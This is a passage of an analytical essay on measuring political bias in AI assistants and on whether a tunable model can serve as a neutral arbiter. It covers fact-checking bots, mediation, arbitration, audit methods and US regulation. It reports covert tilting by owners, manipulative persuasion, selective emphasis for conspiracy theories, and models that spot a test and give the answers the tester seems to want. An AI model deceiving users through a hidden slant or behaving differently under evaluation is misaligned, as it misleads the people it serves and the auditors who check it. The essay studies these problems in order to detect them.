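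Bruinsma and colleagues also measured how far each model was from Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, although Grok was almost equally close to the centre-right Moderates. None of the differences between parties was statistically reliable.

The method may also favour parties with mild opinions. The voter guides place each party at −2, −1, +1 or +2 on each proposal. A model that always wrote balanced text would score 0 on every proposal, so it would be closest to the party with the fewest strong positions, whether left or right. This could greatly affect ChatGPT's result, because it mostly wrote balanced text.

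The whole study is also limited because human coders had not finished checking Gemini's labels, and because one of the tested models was a larger version of the one that did the labelling.

### Why the tests disagree

No assistant comes out best in all of these tests:

| Assistant | Even-handed on mirrored requests (Anthropic) | Left-leaning arguments only (Washington Post) | Mostly balanced text on Swedish proposals (Bruinsma and colleagues) | Extra approval from liberals (Stray and colleagues) |
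|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 89% | 80% | 77 of 107 | 0.12 |
| Claude | 94–95% | 43% | 31 of 107 | 0.06 |
| Gemini | 97% | 7% | 43 of 107 | 0.07 |
| Grok | 96% | 40% | 9 of 107 | 0.01 |

ChatGPT was the most slanted in the Post's test and the most balanced in the Swedish one. Grok had the smallest approval gap but the least balanced Swedish texts. The tests used different versions of each assistant, which probably explains some of the disagreement, but they also measured different things.

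Scores depend heavily on the task. The Post asked direct questions and allowed at most 30 words, so a model that stated a position had little room for the other side. Gemini still included both sides, so the limit didn't force a one-sided answer. The Swedish study allowed long texts, in which an assistant can easily add objections. In Anthropic's test, most requests specified which side to argue for, so the model's default position had little effect. That is why Claude could treat 95% of mirrored requests alike while a later version gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers to the Post.

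The choice of questions also affects the result. In Stray and colleagues' study, most models' answers about school vouchers and hate speech pleased conservatives more than liberals, so a test with more questions like these would have found less of a leftward lean. Some disputes don't fit a left-right scale well. People's views on labour unions and the death penalty, for example, had little connection with whether they were liberal or conservative on other issues. Small changes in wording can also change an answer, as earlier sections described.

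Any measure of lean depends on where a country's political centre is, so the same kind of answer may look partisan in the United States and fairly ordinary in Sweden. Support for a publicly funded health system, for example, counts as left-wing in the United States, but parties across the Swedish parliament support one. In the American version of the Swedish test, *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) found that all the models tested were closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

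Finally, the studies used different judges. The Post, Westwood's team and Stray's team used American categories or American raters, while OpenAI, Anthropic and the Swedish researchers used language models. Models apply a rule more consistently than people, who agreed on only 85% of pairs in a test similar to Anthropic's. But consistent graders can share a slant. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning, and correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. A grader that makes these errors might label a balanced answer left-leaning and miss a rightward lean in another.

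### Where the leftward lean comes from

Despite these differences, the American tests mostly show a lean in the same direction. The training data is part of the reason. Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents at every stage of Olmo 3's training that they sampled, though we can only assume that ChatGPT and Claude had similar data.

Companies' fine-tuning after pretraining probably adds to the lean. Sakhawat and colleagues found that closed models, which companies offer only as a service, were markedly more progressive on cultural questions than models anyone can download. Fine-tuning could explain the difference, but closed models may also differ in size and training text. The lean can also spread from one company to another. The Decoder suggests that Grok still gives many left-leaning answers because xAI trained it on the same data as other chatbots, or even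 on their output.

Part of the measured lean may come from the tests themselves. Törnberg and Schimmel's results suggest that models adjust their answers as if a left-leaning researcher were asking. Some questions are also partly factual, and the evidence on the factual part favours the left-leaning answer. No study has measured how much each of these causes contributes to the lean of a leading assistant.

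Brookings tested seven chatbots in autumn 2025 and found that only xAI's Grok had noticeably changed its politics in response to the new government in Washington. A company can reduce the political lean in its assistant's answers if it wants to. Gemini was the most neutral in Westwood's study and in the Post's test a year later, although Google presumably trains it on much the same web as its rivals. In Westwood's study, just adding an instruction to be neutral reduced the slant people saw, especially among Republicans.

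## Whether a system that can be tuned can be a neutral arbiter

A neutral arbiter is a system that people on opposing sides rely on to settle facts or weigh arguments without favouring either. Some people already use AI this way. They ask Grok whether a post on X is true, have a model write a group's common position, or let one draft the decision in a construction dispute. These models all have owners who could change their views, which gives sceptics a simple argument:

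1. A model's owner can give it a stance, through training or instructions.
2. Someone having an ordinary conversation with the model often can't tell.
3. A tilted model therefore gives fair-seeming answers nearly as often as a fair one does.
4. So a fair-seeming answer is weak evidence that the model is fair, and opponents shouldn't accept it as their arbiter on that basis.

Bayes' rule shows how weak the evidence is:

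odds that the model is fair, after an answer = odds before × P(answer | fair model) / P(answer | tilted model)

Suppose a fair model gives fair-seeming answers 95% of the time and a tilted one 80%. Someone who starts out thinking both equally likely should be 54% confident that the model is fair after one fair-seeming answer, and 85% confident after ten. A visibly slanted answer, which the tilted model gives four times as often, would cancel out about eight fair-seeming ones. This calculation assumes that the tilt could appear in any of the answers. If the owner has tilted the model only on trade unions, ten fair-seeming answers about immigration don't help distinguish it from a fair model.

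### How well the premises hold up

There is good evidence that owners can change the values a model expresses. Rozado moved a model to the political right with fewer than 600 examples, and xAI apparently changed one of Grok's answers overnight. Plausible false facts are also fairly easy to implant, but implanted claims that contradict basic science remain brittle. These results show that an owner could tilt a model, as a newspaper's owner could tilt its coverage, but not that any particular owner has done so.

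The evidence on whether people notice a model's bias is more mixed. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues had 299 Americans talk with GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made the model liberal for some participants and conservative for others. Afterwards, 54% of the people who had talked with a biased model said it was biased, little better than chance. Those who noticed the bias changed their views about as much as those who didn't, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference.

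People were better at recognising slant when it was labelled. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans used fact-checking bots that relied on either left-leaning or right-leaning news outlets. Most participants perceived the slant correctly, but they had cues that ordinary assistants don't provide. The researchers had named some of the outlets in advance, and the software coloured each citation blue or red.

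Noticing the slant did little to protect participants from the bots' mistakes. When a bot wrongly called a true headline false, participants' trust in the headline fell by about one point on a five-point scale. Trust rose by about the same amount when a bot correctly called a true headline true.

Warning people that a model is politically biased can make it less persuasive, even when its advice is good. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants were first warned that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28%, and people argued back more. ChatGPT was defending the consensus among economists, so the warning made people less likely to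 accept a sound correction.

The sceptical argument also applies only to what one person can learn from conversation. Testers who ask an assistant many matched questions can find a lean that individual users miss, as the New York Times did with Grok. But their results can quickly go out of date, because the owner can change the instructions after the test.

### What a tilted assistant does to opinions

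During the 2024 US presidential campaign, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) recruited 935 registered voters for *Hidden Persuaders*. Most of them exchanged five messages with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 about the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump, while a control group wrote their own thoughts. Nobody had told the models to persuade anyone, but they favoured Biden, and his lead among the people who talked with them grew from 0.7% to 4.6%.

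The lead makes the effect look larger than it was, because it counts someone who moves from exactly neutral to barely favouring Biden as a new Biden voter. Participants' average leaning toward Biden rose only from 50.8% to 52.4%. Compared with the control group, the models' effect was 1.5 to 2.3 points.

A later experiment found no detectable effect of this kind when models were not told to take a side. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had voters discuss policy issues with a range of these models, and the results ruled out even the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. When the researchers told a model to argue one side, attitudes shifted by more than 10 points compared with conversations without that instruction.

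The two experiments used different models and questions, and neither measured the effects of months of daily use. But together they suggest that an assistant's ordinary political lean has little effect in one conversation, while deliberate steering can have a large one. That makes the owner's intentions more important than the model's default politics.

In Fisher and colleagues' second task, steered models influenced participants' decisions. Participants acted as a city's mayor and divided money among four services before and after talking with a model. Democrats who talked with the conservative model cut education by 5.7 percentage points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked with the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

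In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of what makes a model persuasive, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Training and prompting mattered most: training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and prompting by as much as 27%. Tailoring arguments to the user added less than one point. About 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

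An owner with few resources could use these methods too. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on earlier conversations to predict which replies would change minds, then had it choose from at least 12 candidate replies that Llama 3.1 8B generated at each turn. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims, and those claims were less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a newer version of GPT-4o to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors don't seem to have caused the persuasion, since telling another model to make up information didn't make it more persuasive.

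### Facts are easier to protect than emphasis

Defenders of AI arbiters can reply with the coherence argument that a false worldview makes a model less useful, so its owner has a reason not to distort its facts. This reply is strong for factual disputes, but much weaker when a model slants its answers by choosing which true facts to mention.

Experiments on conspiracy theories show both sides of this. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans each discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The model argued either for the theory or against it, and participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after:

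| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Most of the models could strengthen belief in the theories about as well as they could weaken it, even though nearly all the theories were false. In the first experiment, participants rated the model as about equally unbiased whichever side it argued, and their trust in AI rose more after the model had argued for the theory. But after a second conversation in which a model corrected the false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start.

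Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its power to mislead by almost two-thirds. In about 15% of these conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory at all. It often started by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, which lowered belief by 14.4 points. The coherence argument predicts something like this, because most true facts about a false theory count against it.

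But in the other 85% of conversations, the model kept 64% of its usual effect while making few false claims. It emphasised suggestive facts and left out context. If a model can argue this way for a conspiracy theory, it should be able to do so much more easily for either side of the minimum wage debate, because plenty of true facts support each side.

The two experiments with slanted bots also fit this explanation. Fisher and colleagues' slanted models used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but framed the budget differently. The conservative model stressed safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one stressed equity and vulnerable residents. In He and colleagues' study, the left-leaning bot correctly judged 88% to 91% of headlines and the right-leaning bot 80% to 91%. Both bots had to consult fact-checking sites where possible, so their sources were less one-sided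 than they could have been. A fact-checker could have approved most of these bots' answers without noticing the slant.

### Rival models, human arbiters and correction

Another reply is that users don't have to rely on one model. If xAI tilts Grok on a question, they can also ask Claude and Gemini, and the disagreement will show that something is wrong. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) compared a sample of Grok's verdicts on X posts with those of Perplexity's model. Among the posts Perplexity's model could judge, it agreed with Grok on 84.2% of those Grok had called true and 79.8% of those Grok had called false.

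Comparing models from different companies works well for detecting a lean that only one company has introduced, but it can't detect one that all the companies share. Aldahoul and colleagues gave 41 models questions from a large American election survey, and every one came out on the Democratic side of the scale. These models would often agree on a political question, but that wouldn't make their answer neutral.

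People may also not want to compare bots. When He and colleagues let participants choose one, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning bot and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) suggests varying the personas that users encounter, so they wouldn't have to seek out a rival bot, but notes that researchers have barely studied whether this helps.

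Comparing AI with a perfect human arbiter is also unfair. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes evidence that judges give too much weight to striking information and make systematic mistakes about high-risk defendants. Human fact-checkers face outside pressure, including financial trouble and attacks from politicians, as Jacobson (2026) describes in *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*. If an AI arbiter makes fewer mistakes than the people it would replace, the fact that it can be tuned is not a good enough reason to reject it.

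That reply is convincing when researchers have compared the two on the same task, but the machine doesn't always do better. The same review describes a risk-scoring tool whose recommendations had more errors than human judges' decisions and were unnecessarily harsh on bail.

The owner of a popular assistant can change its answers for millions of people with one edit. Someone who wants to control a country's judges has to influence many people separately, and higher courts can overturn the judges' rulings.

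The last reply to the sceptical argument is that if an owner can tune a lean into a model, a developer can also tune one out. Potter and colleagues reduced the leftward lean of two Llama models by adjusting their internal activations. A developer can also build in resistance to misuse. When Costello and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it usually argued against the theories instead, and belief in them fell by 14 points.

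Every assistant needs some post-training, so developers can't make one neutral by leaving the model alone. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three models before and after post-training. The untuned versions gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, while the finished assistants' answers were close to those of strong Democrats. This fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuning strongly affects how often a lean appears. However, untuned models can be poor at answering surveys, and the researchers had to drop a fourth model because its untuned version always chose the first option.

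The fact that a model can be tuned is no reason to think a fair model is impossible. But users still have to trust whoever does the tuning, and a developer's claim to have removed a bias needs outside checks as much as any other claim.

### Checking claims on X

X is probably the most visible place where people use AI as an arbiter. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected requests for fact-checks that users sent to Grok and Perplexity's bot in *@Grok Is This True?*. Wack and Warren report their updated count as 1,555,275 requests in English between February and September 2025. On 188 posts, Grok 3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. Grok was about as reliable as they were by this measure, but the measure leaves a lot of room for dispute.

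Users often can't check Grok's reasoning. Wack and Warren examined 47,899 requests from early 2026 and found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that Grok's replies usually reach only small audiences, so other users are unlikely to catch many errors.

Grok has fact-checked poorly during breaking news, when reliable sources are scarce. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) documents problems in June 2025, and RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* describes similar ones in March 2026.

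Grok also seems less able to serve both sides because of its owner's reputation, even when its verdicts are accurate. In an earlier version of their paper, Renault and colleagues showed AI fact-checks to 1,592 Americans. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional ones do. When participants knew which model had written them, however, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok's fact-checks but not to Perplexity's.

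A better arrangement is to let people on both sides judge the AI's work. X's Community Notes system attaches a correction to a post only if raters who usually disagree find the correction helpful. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested AI-written notes in this system, and raters across the political spectrum found them more helpful than human-written ones. The AI's owner can't get a slanted note published without persuading the other side's raters, although X still controls the software that counts their ratings.

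### Mediating group disagreements

An AI mediator deals with values as well as facts, so it can't rely on evidence to show that it is fair. The best-known example is the Habermas machine, which Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes how it works. Participants write down their opinions, and one language model turns them into several possible group statements. A second model predicts how strongly each participant would endorse each statement. The participants then criticise the leading statement, and the system revises it.

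More than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements, and *Habermolt* (2026) reports that the machine got better ratings than human mediators in a large British study. That is good evidence that people like its statements, but they could also like a statement that leaves out an awkward minority view.

The voting rule makes this a real risk. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) notes that the machine's method for choosing among statements can override a minority to satisfy even a slight majority. Suppose three people slightly prefer a $15 minimum wage to a $12 one, and two find $15 unacceptable. All five could live with $12, but the method picks $15 because the majority prefers it. This can happen without an owner tilting the model, because the rule the designers chose already favours the majority.

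An owner could also influence the result through the first model, because participants can choose only among the statements it writes. Their criticisms offer some protection if they know enough to notice what is missing. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine doesn't inform participants about the issue and relies on them already understanding it.

An AI mediator could set out what a group agrees on and where it still differs, rather than try to produce agreement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes this version of common ground. It would give the mediator less opportunity to hide a minority's objections, and the group could vote on the remaining differences itself.

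### Deciding commercial disputes

Commercial arbitration gives AI a narrower job with more safeguards. In September 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR) announced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. AAA-ICDR (2025) says it trained the system on human arbitrators' reasoning in past construction cases. According to *AI Arbitration* (Gorer, 2026), the system reads the submissions, identifies the issues and drafts a decision, which a human reviews. Mayer Brown (2025) says both parties must agree to use it.

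These conditions answer part of the sceptical argument. The parties don't have to rely on a pleasant conversation to infer that the system is fair, because either can refuse to use it and a human has to check the result. A construction contract also gives the arbitrator a standard that both sides accepted before the dispute, which opponents in a political argument rarely have.

The system could still have a bias that nobody intended. If past arbitrators tended to favour contractors in disputes about delays, a model trained on their reasoning would probably learn to do the same. A reviewer with similar experience might see nothing unusual in the draft, and a property owner with only one case could not notice the pattern. AAA-ICDR plans to extend the system to other industries and more valuable claims, where an undetected bias would cost the losing side more.

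## How outsiders could check an assistant's neutrality

A user can learn little about whether an assistant is fair by chatting with it, but outsiders have better ways to check. To compare them, suppose a company fine-tunes an open model on 200 economics answers and sells it to small businesses as a general assistant called Ledger. Each answer is factually defensible, but they all stress the costs of taxes and regulation. The company promises balanced advice on its website. Ledger resembles Graham and colleagues' Econ-Right, which also moved right on criminal justice and other subjects absent from its training data.

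### Published rules and system prompts

Some companies publish their assistants' system prompts or rules of conduct. A prompt takes minutes to read and can reveal a slant, as Arya's did when users got the assistant to print it. Ledger's prompt wouldn't reveal its slant, because the slant is in the weights and the prompt is just an instruction to be balanced. Outsiders also have to trust that the published prompt is the one the company uses.

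Rules of conduct are useful mainly as a standard for judging an assistant's answers. If Ledger's rules require several perspectives on questions of value, a one-sided answer about whether to tax wealth clearly breaks them. Without such a rule, the company could defend such an answer by saying it has a different idea of neutrality.

### Test questions

Public test sets let anyone repeat a test and compare assistants. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

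A test would catch Ledger only if it included enough economics and reported the results by subject. Anthropic's test of even-handedness has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, or nine per topic. Suppose ten of the topics were economic and the tuning made Ledger fail half of those 90 pairs. Its overall score would drop by only 3.3 points. That is about the gap between the first and fourth models in Anthropic's comparison, and Anthropic treated those models as equivalent.

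The number of questions also matters. Suppose a balanced assistant would favour each side half the time on a set of economics questions, and Ledger favours the right with probability p. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs about

n = (1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

different questions. That comes to about 20 if p is 0.8, 190 if p is 0.6 and 780 if p is 0.55. An organisation can ask that many in an hour, but a customer never will. The calculation also takes for granted that a fair assistant would split evenly on these questions, which is wrong if the evidence favours one side on some of them.

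Once a test is public, the company can train on it, perhaps by accident if the questions are in the web text it collects. Testers can keep some questions secret until after the test, then publish them so that others can check them for slant. They should also include ordinary tasks such as summarising, because a model may detect a political quiz and give the answers the tester seems to want.

Outsiders could ask an assistant mirrored questions, such as requests for one memo supporting a higher capital gains tax and another opposing it. This would show whether the assistant refuses to write either memo or argues one half-heartedly. It would miss Ledger's slant if Ledger wrote both memos well but advised against the tax whenever a customer asked an open question.

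To test emphasis, the tester could mirror the facts instead. Ledger would summarise two versions of a report that differ only in whether the minimum wage rise reduced employment. If it opened one summary with the job losses but put the finding of no losses after several caveats in the other, that would reveal a slant even though both summaries were accurate.

### Disclosure of training data

If the company published its 200 answers, one person could read them in an afternoon and see that none mentions what taxes pay for. This would be the most direct evidence of where the slant came from. A summary such as "200 economics questions and answers" would be almost useless, because it would describe a balanced dataset equally well.

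Even with full disclosure, a reader couldn't tell how the model behaves. Econ-Right, for example, expressed views on policing that weren't in its training data. Pretraining data is also too large to read. Reading Olmo 3's pretraining mix at 250 words a minute would take one person about 34,000 years, so outsiders have to use automatic classifiers, which may have a slant of their own.

### Reading the traces of fine-tuning

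An outsider who has the weights of both the tuned model and an earlier version can often work out what the fine-tuning was about without seeing the data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. At each of the first five tokens, they recorded the activations in a middle layer and calculated

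δ = average of (h_tuned − h_original)

where h stands for the activations at that token. The web text had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, but δ still carried information about it.

There are two main ways to read δ. The first is to insert it into the model's activations on another prompt and record which words become likely. For a model trained on false facts about baking, these included "culinary". The second is to add a scaled-up δ to the tuned model's activations while it writes. A model trained on risky financial advice, steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, started promoting high-growth stocks.

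To find out how useful these clues were, the researchers gave them to GPT-5 and had it describe the purpose of the fine-tuning. For comparison, they had GPT-5 do the same without the clues, using only the models' answers. The test covered 33 tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights:

| What GPT-5 had | Identified the broad purpose | Identified much of the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Clues from δ and 5 questions to both models | 91% | 30% |
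| Clues from δ and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| No clues and 50 questions to both models | 39% | 1% |

The method requires an earlier model because the activations at any token mostly reflect the text and what the model learned before fine-tuning. Subtracting the earlier model's activations removes what the two versions share. The earlier model can be older than the immediate predecessor. In tests on two small models with five false facts, Minder and colleagues got similar results when they compared the tuned assistant with the base model from before post-training.

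Outsiders could therefore compare Brighteon's Enoch with Mistral Nemo, or Perplexity's R1 1776 with DeepSeek's R1. They couldn't do this with Arya, whose base model Gab hasn't disclosed, or with ChatGPT and Claude, whose weights are private.

Mixing other text into the training data weakens the trace. When every training document is about baking, the model can predict them better with a constant bias toward baking, even at the start of an unrelated text. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the part of the tuned models' activations that lay along δ with the corresponding part from the original model. The tuned models became worse at predicting their training documents, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary web text. If much of the training data is about other subjects, a constant bias toward baking makes the model worse at predicting that data, so training discourages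 the bias.

Adding one page of web text for every ten training documents substantially reduced the trace. With equal amounts of each, GPT-5's average grade was no higher than the grade for naming the broad topic. Belief in the false facts also weakened in one small model but held up much better in the other two. Training can therefore change a model's beliefs even when most of the trace is gone. Ordinary post-training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

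If the company released Ledger's weights, this check would probably find words like "tax" and "regulation". These words would give testers a good reason to ask more economics questions, but they might not show which side Ledger favours. Some of the 33 models had learned a false result for the Kansas abortion vote, but none had training that favoured one political side, so it is unclear how well the check would detect a slant. If the company had mixed its 200 answers with thousands of everyday examples, the check might find nothing. A developer who hid its aims could make any of these checks less reliable.

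### What the US government asks for

The US government requires some of this evidence from companies that sell it language models. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, limits federal agencies to models that meet two principles. The first, truth-seeking, covers historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and admitting uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids manipulating answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

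The president's budget office turned the order into contract requirements that December. Its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeated both principles but dropped the words "such as DEI". The guidance gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and it lapses after two years unless the office extends it. By May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) had issued instructions to put the principles into its contracts.

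The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a broader policy on 1 July 2026. The draft would apply to companies that market AI systems, whether or not the government is a customer.

| Rule | What violates it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Ideological judgments that a developer builds in on purpose, unless the user asked for them or can readily see them | The system prompt, specifications, test results or similar documents |
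| Budget office guidance, December 2025 | The same | A use policy, a summary of the model and its training, user guides and a way to report bad answers; agencies can ask for more |
| FTC draft, July 2026 | Steering answers toward an undisclosed ideological aim that consumers wouldn't expect | No routine documents; the FTC would have to show that a company misled consumers |

Under the order, whether an assistant counts as neutral depends on what its developer intended and disclosed. If the people who wrote Ledger's 200 answers happened to share an outlook, the company would not have encoded it intentionally, so Ledger could comply while giving slanted advice. A company that openly sold a libertarian assistant could also comply.

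The basic documents probably wouldn't expose Ledger. The guidance also lets agencies request system prompts, the results of bias tests with paired political questions, and details of any fine-tuning by a reseller, which might reveal more. But the vendor runs the bias tests itself, and agencies are supposed to avoid demanding the weights where practicable, so they usually couldn't look for traces in the activations.

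The FTC's draft relies on the ordinary law of deception. Reed Smith, a law firm, summarises deception as a claim, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters. The draft, as quoted in TechFreedom (2026), refers to undisclosed biases that contradict "explicit and implicit claims of accuracy and neutrality". Ledger's website makes such a claim, so a deliberate slant would fit this theory well, though an accidental one would be a harder case.

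The FTC voted 2-0 to seek comments until 31 July on its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The official record still listed the statement as proposed at the end of August, and no final version seems to have appeared since.

### Whether a government can define neutrality

A government that decides what counts as neutral can impose its own slant. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute, objected that agencies would withhold contracts from companies that didn't meet the agencies' own definitions of truth-seeking and neutrality, and predicted that this would promote censorship. The order's wording supports this concern, because its only example of a dogma is DEI, under which it lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. An official could therefore object to an assistant for accurately describing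 research on discrimination in hiring.

The budget office's guidance removed that example but has a less obvious asymmetry. Agencies can ask whether a vendor changed its model to comply with the rules of any government except the US federal government. The answer would reveal a change made for China or Colorado, but not one made for the federal government.

The FTC's proposal met similar criticism. The commission said that companies could break the law by training chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers (Rozen and Godoy, 2026). EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argued that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by letting the commission decide which answers are accurate enough. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) objects that the draft misunderstands how companies build AI systems. That is a serious problem because post-training steers every assistant, so the FTC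 has no unsteered version whose answers it could use as a standard of accuracy.

Defenders of the order can reply that it covers only what the government buys, and any customer may choose its suppliers. The order also advises caution about regulating models in the private market, and it lets vendors comply by disclosing their judgments. It is much milder than China's rules, which companies must meet before offering a model to the public. The best argument for the FTC's approach is that a company that promises a balanced model and secretly sells a slanted one misleads its customers, whichever way the slant goes. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) points out that people now use AI for financial, legal and medical questions, which makes its integrity a consumer protection issue.

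The reply works well for rules about disclosure, but much less well when an official has to decide whether an idea is a dogma or an economics answer is accurate. The federal government is also a large customer, so a company that trains one model for everyone may adjust it for all its users to keep a federal contract. A safer rule would require companies to publish their own standard of neutrality and their results on several independent tests, and penalise them only for breaking that standard. The government would then have to show that Ledger's answers don't meet its maker's published standard, without deciding which answer about taxes is right.

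### Evaluators inside the companies

An auditor inside a company could combine all these checks. At Ledger's maker, the auditor could read the 200 answers, compare the model before and after training on them, and search internal messages for evidence that anyone wanted the slant. The executive order's definition depends on intent, which outsiders can rarely establish without this kind of access.

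The largest AI companies started giving outsiders this kind of access in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a six-person team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. The team has company equipment and can use internal tools. METR will publish its findings. Anthropic has no veto over them, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require METR to redact sensitive information.

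METR's first results show that this access can produce independent criticism. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Examples of slanted answers would probably be less useful to competitors, so a report on neutrality might need fewer redactions.

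OpenAI announced a similar programme in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Neither programme seems to cover political neutrality. METR's reports from Anthropic are about how much AI speeds up AI research. OpenAI's earlier account of outside testing for GPT-5 lists subjects such as autonomy, deception, laboratory work and cyberattacks. Evaluators looking for deception might find a model that hides a political aim, but they would have no particular reason to count how often an assistant recommends lower taxes.

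The evaluators could add neutrality to their tests with fairly little extra work, because they already work with the people and systems they would need. These tests would matter most for closed assistants, whose weights outsiders can't access. They wouldn't help with Ledger unless its maker also gave evaluators access, and a small company that retrains an open model has little reason to do that.

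### Control after the check

A company can change a hosted assistant the day after the assistant passes a test. In September 2026 a US appeals court treated this kind of control as a security risk in a case about Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

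The court upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

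The majority's reasoning could apply to any developer, whatever its politics, that can update a model its customers depend on. A customer could reduce the risk by running a fixed copy of the weights on its own computers and repeating the tests before accepting an update. Ledger's customers could do this if its maker released the weights, but they would have to notice the slant already in their copy.
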